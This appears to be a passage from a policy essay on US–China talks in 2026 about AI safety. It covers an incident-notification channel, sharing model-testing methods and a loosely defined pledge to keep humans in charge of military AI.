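The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk, though about much smaller steps. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met on 20 September 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

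After Trump and Xi met in Washington, their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November. Trump remained reluctant to add new safety rules that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

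On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This resembles Belfield's idea of showing a rival the results of risk tests, but sharing methods reveals much less than sharing results. The exchange also needs no joint project, because two national governments can do it themselves.

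Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. In his words, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

A pledge to keep humans in control of military AI would limit both sides equally, but nobody has defined it. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's own account said that AI should remain under human control but named no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. It also notes that Joe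 Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a narrower promise than the one Bessent described. Neither government has explained how the new pledge would work or who would monitor it, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Both sides give up little under the pledge, because each can keep building military AI as long as a person gives the order. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved without really deciding.

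America's allies are not part of this dialogue. If they joined an AI project, they would have to decide whether Washington could negotiate the project's limits with Beijing on their behalf, as it negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty with Moscow before showing West Germany the wording. Trump and Xi, whose dispute over chips is unresolved, expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
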